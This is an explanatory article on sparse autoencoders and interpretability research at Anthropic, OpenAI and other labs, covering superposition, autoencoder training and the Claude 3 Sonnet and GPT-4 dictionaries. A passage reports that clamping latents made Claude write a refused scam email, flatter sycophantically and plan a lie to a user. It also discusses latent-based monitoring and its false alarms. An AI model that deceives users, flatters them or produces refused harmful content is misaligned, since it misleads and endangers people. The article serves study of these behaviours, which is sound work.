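# Sparse Autoencoders and the Search for Monosemantic Features at OpenAI, EleutherAI and Other Labs

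## What a sparse autoencoder does and why researchers train one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the vector of numbers that the larger model computes at a chosen point, represents it with a few active units, and rebuilds the original vector from them. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for a single recognisable thing, such as Korean text or a particular city. Anthropic published a detailed demonstration on a tiny language model in October 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the interpretability company Goodfire have also trained SAEs.

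Research on sparse autoencoders belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network does by studying its internal parts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that the field is needed because developers design only the training process, and the network learns its own mechanisms, which in almost all cases nobody understands.

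### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates each vector, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They change with the text, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

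Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (often called an MLP), which works on one token at a time. The hidden units of the feed-forward block are its neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function. In the simplest case this is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

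Both blocks read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added, and it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give an equivalent model. The nonlinear function, by contrast, acts on each neuron separately, which gives at least some reason to expect that one neuron might mean one thing.

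### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons in a neural network respond to a single concept, and these are called monosemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found neurons for curves at a given angle and for dog heads. It also described a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to several different concepts, in this case cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite that neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, which rules out the possibility that it detects some subtle visual property common to all three.

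Language models have the same problem, and it is probably worse in them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model studied at Anthropic that activates on Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. The Alignment Forum essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 count by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in another small language model.

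Neurons with several meanings make a network much harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that can't be considered individually. A monitor attached to the neuron in Anthropic's small model could not distinguish Korean from an HTTP request, and switching the neuron off would disrupt the model's handling of both.

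### The superposition hypothesis

One explanation is that the model has more things to represent than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic developed this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They treat a feature, meaning some property of the input, as a direction in activation space, which is a pattern across many neurons. The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. A 1,000-dimensional space can hold only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, the network uses nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap slightly.

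The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, the others look slightly present too. Whether sharing dimensions is worth the interference depends on how often features occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this with a two-feature calculation. Each feature is independently present (value 1) with probability p and otherwise absent (value 0), and the network has a single dimension to store both. It can keep one feature and ignore the other, for an expected squared error of p. Or it can store the first as +1 and the second as −1, and read them back with one ReLU for each sign. That fails only when both are present, because they cancel and both read as absent, so the expected error is 2p². Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and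 0.01 without.

Elhage and colleagues used toy models to test whether training finds such arrangements. They generated artificial inputs made of known features, each zero most of the time, and trained a small network to compress those inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. With 20 features and five dimensions, a linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at the output did the same when features were common. As the researchers made the features rarer, it began to store extra ones along overlapping directions, starting with the less important. With two features and one dimension, the change from ignoring a feature to storing it alongside the other was abrupt, like a phase change in physics. When the network stored five equally important rare features in two dimensions, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

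These experiments show that superposition can arise in ordinary training, in a setting where researchers invented the features and so knew what they were. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons can also appear even when a network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Two features may have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both. Random starting weights can also assign several features to one neuron. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model, and Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in 2026 that superposition had been misdiagnosed. The cause matters because only superposition gives a reason to look for more directions than the activation space has dimensions.

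### Dictionary learning as a remedy

If features are in superposition, researchers could try to train models that avoid it, or find the overlapping directions in a trained model. Bricken and colleagues first spent considerable time trying to avoid superposition, then gave up. Even when they let only one neuron be active at a time, which removes superposition, individual neurons were still polysemantic.

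Training can favor a polysemantic neuron, one that fires for several features, because it can give a lower loss than a neuron that fires for only one. An example is a network with one on-off neuron and four equally likely features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

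That left searching for features after the model was trained, using a method mathematicians call dictionary learning. Researchers collect a large number of activation vectors and look for a fixed set of directions, the dictionary, such that every vector is close to a weighted sum of just a few of them. The idea is older than language models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on word vectors, where the vector for "tie" was a sum whose main parts lie close to words for clothing and words for competition records. Standard techniques such as principal component analysis cannot find such a dictionary because they never return more directions than there are dimensions.

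A dictionary with more directions than dimensions allows many ways of writing the same vector, so working out which features are present means solving for more unknowns than there are equations. Assuming that few of the unknowns are nonzero makes this possible, but the exact problem is still NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms before they settled on a sparse autoencoder, an approximation that takes less compute and can train on billions of vectors. They also worried that the classical algorithms might recover information that the model itself cannot use. A sparse autoencoder has roughly the same form as one of the model's own feed-forward blocks, so it should be able to extract about as much as the model can.

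### The basic autoencoder

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version in two lines. For an activation vector x,

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a constant baseline vector, b_pre, from x and multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, each row of which is a detector for one unit. Adding b_enc shifts each detector's output, and a negative shift acts as a threshold below which the ReLU returns zero. The result, z, is a list of unit values, usually far longer than x, with most entries at zero. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each value in z by its own column of W_dec, sums the results and adds b_pre back. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary.

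Many papers call the autoencoder's units features. Sharkey and colleagues note that others prefer the word latent, because "feature" already has several meanings. It is useful to call what the autoencoder has learned a latent and what the language model is thought to represent a feature, because whether the two match is an open question in every case.

Training adjusts both matrices and both constant vectors to minimise

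loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error rewards faithful reconstruction. By itself it would be nearly useless, because a network with more latents than dimensions can copy x perfectly in endless ways that pick out nothing meaningful. The second term, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values in z and penalizes any activity in the latents. The researcher chooses λ to set the weight of this penalty relative to the squared error. Bricken and colleagues also constrain the decoder's columns to length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.

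Researchers usually measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on one token. Training does not minimise L0 directly because it is a count, which a small change in the weights usually leaves unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient. A lower L0 makes the result easier to interpret but normally comes with a larger reconstruction error. Low values of both are not enough to make an autoencoder useful. An enormous dictionary could give every data point its own latent, with an L0 of 1 and no error, and still explain nothing.

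During training, some latents stop activating on any input. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and in their experiments up to 90 per cent died when they did nothing to prevent it. If a ReLU unit's pre-activation is negative on every input, the unit always outputs zero, and the reconstruction loss provides no gradient to revive it. Dead latents waste computation and make the reconstruction worse. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for inactive units and reset their detectors to match data points that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

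### A worked example with three directions

The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane. Their directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ have length one and lie 120 degrees apart, as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. These directions are the columns of the decoder, the encoder is the decoder's transpose, and all biases are zero. Each latent computes the dot product of the input with its own direction and replaces a negative result with zero. The dot product of any two different directions is −½.

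| Input | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | Latents | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2d₁ | 0 |
| d₁ + d₂ | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½(d₁ + d₂) | 0.25 |
| d₁ + d₂ + d₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the autoencoder recovers the input exactly, whatever its size. With two present, each lowers the other's reading by ½. The autoencoder identifies the right pair, but the reconstruction is half the proper length. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the input is the zero vector, as it is when no feature is present. The squared error in that row is zero even though the autoencoder has missed every feature, so a perfect reconstruction score doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the features.

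The failures in the second and third rows have different causes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three directions for red, green and blue, and show that a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point of the plane. If colours may mix at most two of the three, each point corresponds to only one colour. The vector for d₁ + d₂ therefore still contains the information, and a slower method that searched for the sparsest explanation would recover it. The encoder is too simple to do this with any weights. Its first latent would have to output 1 on d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃, so it could not respond to d₂ or d₃ at all, and in a plane such a detector cannot respond to d₁ either. No method could recover the sum of all three.

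This is why the approach depends on sparsity. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. That share rises to more than half if each feature is present in half of all inputs. Real models have far more dimensions, which reduces the problem. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, a million directions can in principle be arranged so that no two overlap by more than about 0.01, compared with ½ in the plane.

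In the same example, the three directions sum to zero, so 2d₁ is the same vector as 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃. Both descriptions reconstruct it perfectly, but the latents add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the L1 penalty favours the first, which has only one active latent. The penalty also pushes every active latent towards zero, including those that are right. If one latent with value z has to represent 2d₁, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2, always a little less than the correct value of 2. OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 avoided this shrinkage by replacing the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps only the k largest latents.

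### What researchers wanted from the features

Researchers hoped to use a good dictionary in three ways, all of which Bricken and colleagues listed in 2023. The first was to describe what a model is doing. The autoencoder would list a few named latents for each token, instead of the thousands of ambiguous numbers in a neuron-by-neuron account, and researchers could trace what each latent contributed to the output. The second was to monitor a model by watching for a particular latent while the model runs. The third was to steer a model by adding a multiple of one decoder column to the activations, which should strengthen the corresponding concept and change the model's behaviour predictably.

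Elhage and colleagues also had a more ambitious aim related to safety, which was to be able to list every feature in a model. Testing examples cannot prove that a model will never deliberately deceive, because that claim covers everything the model might do. With a complete list, researchers might show that the features related to deception play no part in certain computations. An incomplete list would support much weaker conclusions, which is one reason reconstruction error matters so much to this programme.

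Training does not name the latents, however. The autoencoder is trained only on activation vectors, and each latent is identified by a number, such as 4,017. To label one, someone collects the passages on which it was most active, looks for what they have in common and writes down a guess. That guess can easily be wrong. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent-looking patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as for real neurons. The strongest examples can also make a unit seem more specific than it is. In some of the toy models, neurons responded to one feature at high activation and to a mix of others at lower levels. Some latents also remain polysemantic, which *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as a persistent failure. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026),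 in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, therefore treat a label as a hypothesis. It should predict when the latent activates on text that was not used to write the label, including near misses on which the latent should stay inactive.

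## Anthropic's first autoencoders, from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic first tried the full method on a language model with a single layer, consisting of one attention block and one feed-forward block of 512 neurons. This is about the smallest language model that has neurons to explain. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens of public text, recorded 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity, and trained autoencoders on those samples. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 512 latents, matching the number of neurons, to 131,072. The team studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

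Labels are easier to test in a one-layer model. Only one step follows the feed-forward block, and it turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token, so researchers can calculate almost directly which tokens a latent makes more likely. The autoencoder has no access to those scores during training, so if a latent that activates on Arabic text also raises the scores of Arabic characters, the match is independent evidence that the model uses the latent's direction.

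### Why Anthropic stopped trying to train superposition away

The team had also hoped to train a model whose neurons were monosemantic from the start, even if the model was much weaker. They gave up because training can favour neurons that respond to more than one feature. In the example with four equally likely features, a neuron that fired for two of them gave a lower loss than a neuron that fired for just one. The same arithmetic applies to each neuron in a larger model whose neurons fire one at a time.

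The outcome depends on how training scores a prediction. Language models learn from the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token. Suppose training instead used the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. A neuron that fires only for feature A would then give no error on A and an error of (⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)² = ⅔ on each of the other three features, for an average of ½. A neuron that fires for A and B would give an error of (½)² + (½)² = ½ every time, so the ambiguous neuron would no longer have an advantage. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, so Bricken and colleagues did not expect the same pressure to make their latents ambiguous.

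### Checking the latents of the one-layer model

One of the 4,096 latents activates on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share rises with activation strength, from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron is as specific to Arabic. The neuron whose activity tracks the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

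In a random sample of text, the latent also failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the". A different Arabic latent fired on exactly those five, so a monitor that used only the main latent would have missed them.

Bricken and colleagues had picked this latent, along with ones for Hebrew and DNA sequences, because a short program can recognise the text each one responds to. To judge ordinary latents, a single rater, who was also an author, scored 412 ranges of activation from a random set of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Scores went up to 14 and were higher when the rater's explanation was confident, specific, and consistent with both the text that activated the unit and the tokens the unit promoted. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the rater could not form a guess.

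Anthropic's language model Claude repeated the comparison on a larger scale. It read examples of a latent's or neuron's activity, wrote an explanation, and then used only the explanation to predict activity on new text. Its predictions were much more accurate for latents than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the explanations to judge whether a latent or neuron promoted a given token. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

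A dictionary can have well-labelled latents and still leave out much of what the layer does. To measure how much it keeps, the researchers ran the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the neurons' real activity and computed

share of loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is the loss with the neurons' activity set to zero. The dictionary with 4,096 latents recovered 79%, and the one with 131,072 recovered 94.5%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's success, because the reconstruction includes every latent, whether or not anyone can interpret it. The researchers also expected the rest to be a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take more latents than the last.

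The team tested whether the autoencoder's latents reflected what the model had learned or only patterns in the text. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the model and trained a new dictionary on the scrambled version. Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The richer latents in the original dictionary therefore depended on what the model had learned.

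Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and also found that many latents were interpretable. However, more than half of the latents almost never fired. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired.

### Feature splitting

The number of latents about a subject depends on the dictionary's size. The clearest case is base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, the 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

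In the dictionary of 4,096, one of the three base64 latents fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The digit latent gives a much lower score to another digit as the next token. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token means that the next character is not a digit. The third latent puzzled the researchers until they decoded some of the strings on which it fired and found readable text. The strings that most strongly activated the other two did not contain any. Nobody had thought to look for this distinction, and finding it is a good argument for a method that doesn't need a list of concepts in advance.

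Splitting also makes it harder to say what counts as one feature. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical prose. The researchers conjectured that the model stores families of similar features along nearly parallel directions, and that a small dictionary has one broad latent for each family. If so, a small dictionary is a reasonable summary of a large one.

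They also considered that the sparsity penalty might create some of the narrow latents. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics" along two perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate latents would incur an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent for "the in physics", pointing along the diagonal, would reconstruct the same vector with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. The autoencoder can thus lower its loss by learning a combined concept that the model does not use. Another explanation is that the model itself has a dedicated feature for "the in physics", which could let it predict the next noun more sharply than adding a general score for words after "the" to a general score for physics words. Bricken and colleagues thought this second explanation was probably true to some extent, but their experiment could not separate the two.

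### Whether the same latents come back

If the latents reflect something real, a second model trained on the same text should produce similar ones. The team trained another one-layer transformer from a different random starting point, then trained a separate dictionary on it. They matched each latent in the first dictionary to the latent in the second whose activity correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The Arabic latent had a correlation of 0.91 with its match.

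This makes it unlikely that the latents are accidents of one training run. However, the researchers acknowledged that this is the weakest kind of universality, because both models had the same design and the same data. Other groups provided better evidence. They had reported similar features in other models, including a detector for German text, and Cunningham and colleagues had independently found interpretable latents in somewhat larger language models.

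Whether the method would scale to a much larger model remained an open question, partly because of the compute required. For a single feed-forward block with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary with 100 times as many latents would need about 20 billion parameters. Bricken and colleagues thought an autoencoder could plausibly take more compute to train than the model it was meant to explain.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

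In May 2024, Anthropic researchers trained three autoencoders on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model at the time, and reported the results in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). They used the residual stream halfway through the network because it is narrower than a feed-forward block, and so takes less computation to work with, and because they expected the middle of the model to hold its more abstract concepts. In small trial runs, the autoencoder's loss fell steadily as a power of the computation used to train it, which let the team choose settings for the large runs in advance.

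| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead after training | Latents still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working latents. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

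The latents were far more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers gave Claude the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and this latent had the highest average activation in each one. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another latent, for hidden backdoors in computer code, responded to photographs of concealed cameras.

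The team narrowed down the label for one latent, which responds to errors in code, by testing it on different kinds of mistakes. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python code, so it might have been a detector for Python mistakes or for typing errors. But it also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python, and it did not fire on a similar misspelling in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and other faults that involved no misspelling. The team concluded that it represents a broad range of code errors, though probably not all of them.

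The dictionary could also show intermediate steps in a calculation. Claude can name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which requires going from Bryant to Los Angeles, to California, to Sacramento. When Templeton and colleagues switched off active latents one by one, the five that mattered most to the answer were those for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, Bryant's team. These would have been hard to find by looking for strong activity, since the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten that mattered most. The researchers described the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and they found little of interest when they used the same procedure on other prompts.

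### Steering Claude

To test whether a latent affects behaviour, Templeton and colleagues held it at a chosen value while the model ran, which they called clamping. The autoencoder first splits the activation vector x into its reconstruction and an error. The researchers then change one latent's value from z to c, and leave the error and all the other latents alone. If d is that latent's decoder column, the rest of the model receives

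x + (c − z)d

They did this at every token. Interesting results usually required values well outside the latent's normal range, up to ten times its highest recorded activation. At around a hundred times that maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

When the code-error latent was set to three times its maximum, Claude invented an error message for a correct program. Setting the latent to minus five times its maximum made Claude respond to a faulty program with the output that the program would have produced without the fault. With a latent for addition at five times its maximum, Claude reported that a function which multiplies 1 by 2 returns 3, and explained that the function adds its inputs.

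The Golden Gate Bridge latent became the best-known example. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, Claude answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" when the latent was set to ten times its maximum. Later that week the company put a version of the model online for 24 hours with the latent turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and wrote love stories about a car longing to cross it. In another piece titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison, an outside user, described asking the model for names for a pet pelican and getting Golden Gate as the first suggestion.

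Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to pretend to be a bridge nor trained it further. The demonstration showed that researchers can find a concept inside a commercial model and amplify it. It is weaker evidence of what the latent does in ordinary use, where its activation never comes near the level the researchers imposed.

### Latents related to deception, flattery and crime

Anthropic's reason for funding the work was safety, and the team searched the dictionaries for latents connected with harm. They found ones for biological weapons, scam emails, security flaws in code, power-seeking, secrecy and sycophantic praise, meaning flattery that ignores the truth. Clamping these changed what Claude did:

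- With the sycophantic-praise latent at five times its maximum, Claude told a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" that the saying was a work of genius. Normally it pointed out that the phrase is old.
- With the scam-email latent at ten times its maximum, Claude wrote a scam email that it would otherwise have refused to write.
- With the secrecy latent at five times its maximum, Claude used a private scratchpad to plan a lie to the user.

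In another test, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer can't delete text from its input, but Claude normally said that it had forgotten the word. A latent for inner conflict was active just before this false answer. When the researchers raised that latent to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. These results come from a single prompt, which the researchers chose because it reliably made Claude say something untrue. They don't show whether either latent would reveal a lie the researchers did not already know about.

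Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly might be. A model trained on a great deal of fiction will represent betrayal whether or not it would betray anyone, so finding a betrayal latent is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

They also compared the latents with a method that needs much less compute. It takes the average activation on one or two examples of a concept, subtracts the average on one or two contrasting examples, and steers with the difference. In seven cases where a latent had worked, this method did about as well in two and failed in five. Choosing only cases where the latent had succeeded favors the latents, and one or two examples is very little data. The team accepted that with more examples, older methods like this one might match or beat the dictionary. They thought the dictionary's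 main advantage was revealing concepts that nobody had thought to specify, such as inner conflict.

### What the dictionaries missed

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept was more likely to have its own latent if it appeared more often in text. The chance reached one half at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of living latents, which for the largest dictionary is about once in 12 million words or slightly less often. A dictionary would need roughly a billion living latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion words.

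A reconstruction can preserve information about a concept even when the concept has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City. However, someone monitoring the model for a particular concept would still have to know which combination of latents to watch.

Templeton and colleagues believed that they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that extracting every feature from every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training Claude. This made it impractical to build the complete inventory that Anthropic had once hoped would let it rule out deception.

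The team also had no rigorous test of whether the dictionary was faithful to the model's computation. The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but the team had no principled way to decide how to trade one off against the other, or to tell whether a lower loss meant more faithful features. Some features may also be spread over several layers, and an autoencoder halfway through the network cannot properly capture a feature that later layers help to build.

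### The trouble with naming a latent after its best examples

Within about two weeks of publication, a critic raised a different problem in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. The bridge latent's strongest activations are nearly all on text about the bridge, but strong activations are rare. The critic estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the times the latent is active. At the median activation, Anthropic's automated scoring rated the text irrelevant to the bridge.

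Anthropic's displays make this easy to miss because they divide the range from zero to the maximum activation into equal bands and show examples from each. A band that holds a tiny share of the activations gets as much space as one that holds most of them. The human scoring of the one-layer model also sampled evenly across the range, so its median score of 12 describes a typical activation strength more than a typical instance of a feature activating.

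This matters less for steering, because someone steering a model can clamp the latent far above its normal range, where the label fits well. It is a serious problem for monitoring. The critic imagined shutting down an AI whenever its code-error latent fired. Such a monitor would raise constant false alarms, and a higher threshold would reduce them but let real errors through.

Templeton and colleagues had themselves reported that latents become less specific at weak activations, and they offered several explanations. A weak activation might reflect low confidence or a looser connection to the concept, as when the bridge latent responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. It might also come from interference or a flaw in the dictionary. They were not very concerned, because the largest activations affect the model most and rounding the weakest down to zero barely harmed the reconstruction.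 A commenter on the critic's essay agreed that activation strength should count, but pointed out that weak activations still affect the model's predictions. If the model uses them for something unrelated to the label, deleting a "code error" latent would also damage other abilities.

The critic also checked whether safety-related latents found in one dictionary appear in dictionaries of other sizes. Of 22 that Anthropic listed from the smallest dictionary, only 7 had a recognisable counterpart among those listed from the largest. This probably overstates the instability, since Anthropic's list was not exhaustive and may have omitted some counterparts. Outsiders could not check this because they had no access to the full dictionaries.

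By March 2025, when it published *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic had moved on to linking features into partial accounts of how a model reaches an answer. It later worked on translating activations into written explanations.

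## OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4

On 6 June 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI published an autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on the activations of GPT-4. The researchers came from the interpretability group of Superalignment, a team OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people.

The team no longer existed when the paper came out. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and that OpenAI disbanded the remaining group of about 25 people. Both leaders are among the paper's nine authors. Kahn's anonymous sources also said the team never got anything close to the share of computing power OpenAI had publicly promised it. Jeffrey Wu, who managed the project's core researchers, had left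 by late August, according to Fortune (2024).

Gao and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Most of the paper is about how to train a very large autoencoder reliably and how to judge its quality.

### Keeping only the largest latents

The team took activations from GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not so late that it was specialised for predicting the next token. They trained the autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, in passages of 64 tokens. The researchers also trained many autoencoders on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model whose residual stream has only 768 dimensions, and ran several quality tests only on those.

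The main change from Anthropic's recipe was in how the autoencoder stays sparse. Because the L1 penalty shrinks even the latents that ought to be active, Gao and colleagues dropped it and used TopK, a rule from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

If k is 2 and the encoder computes 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.1, TopK leaves the first two unchanged and sets the last two to zero. The main training loss is just the squared reconstruction error. TopK also lets researchers choose L0 directly. With an L1 penalty, they have to try different values of λ to reach a given L0, which makes it awkward to compare two autoencoders at the same sparsity.

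To test how much shrinkage mattered, the team froze a trained autoencoder's decoder, kept the same latents active, and searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. On average, these values were larger than the encoder's for autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, but not for TopK autoencoders. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two methods, so shrinkage was not the only problem with the L1 autoencoders.

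With 32,768 latents, TopK gave a lower error at a given L0 than the standard ReLU autoencoder, and the gap widened as the dictionary grew. TopK did about as well as the gated autoencoder, which computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

One weakness of TopK is that it gives every token exactly k latents, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes the rule by keeping the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens use more than k latents and others fewer. This gave better reconstructions than TopK on Google's Gemma 2 2B model. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which zeroes any latent below a threshold, as the state of the art. Researchers still use plain TopK as a baseline, as in *Aligned Training* (2026).

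A TopK autoencoder also tends to overfit to the k it was trained with. After training, keeping slightly more than k latents improves the reconstruction, but keeping many more makes it substantially worse. Adding a second reconstruction loss, computed with 4k latents, prevents this but slightly increases the error at k.

### Keeping latents alive

Gao and colleagues lost up to 90% of the latents in some test runs, so they used two remedies that worked well together.

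One was to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Each latent therefore starts out detecting the same direction it adds to the reconstruction, though the two can diverge during training.

The other was an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents something to do. During training, the program takes the error left by the normal reconstruction, e = x − x̂, and uses the most strongly responding dead latents, typically 512 of them, to produce an estimate of that error, ê. The full loss is

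loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually set to 1/32. The second term provides the gradient that dead latents otherwise lack, and it pushes them towards whatever the working ones are failing to reconstruct. It adds only about 10% to the cost of training.

With both remedies, only 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 autoencoder were dead. That left about 15.6 million working latents, compared with about 12 million in Anthropic's largest dictionary, which had twice as many latents in total.

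To train the largest autoencoder, the team split it into 512 pieces across many processors and wrote code that skips most of the multiplications by zero, which in theory makes training up to six times as efficient.

### How the error falls with more latents

The team wanted to know how much a larger dictionary would help, so they trained autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-4's activations until further training stopped reducing the error. They then fitted a formula to the results, where n is the number of latents and k the number active on each token:

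L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

L is the squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 0 is therefore a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than that guess. The fitted coefficients are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. (This α has nothing to do with the weight on the auxiliary loss.)

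For k = 32, the formula simplifies to roughly

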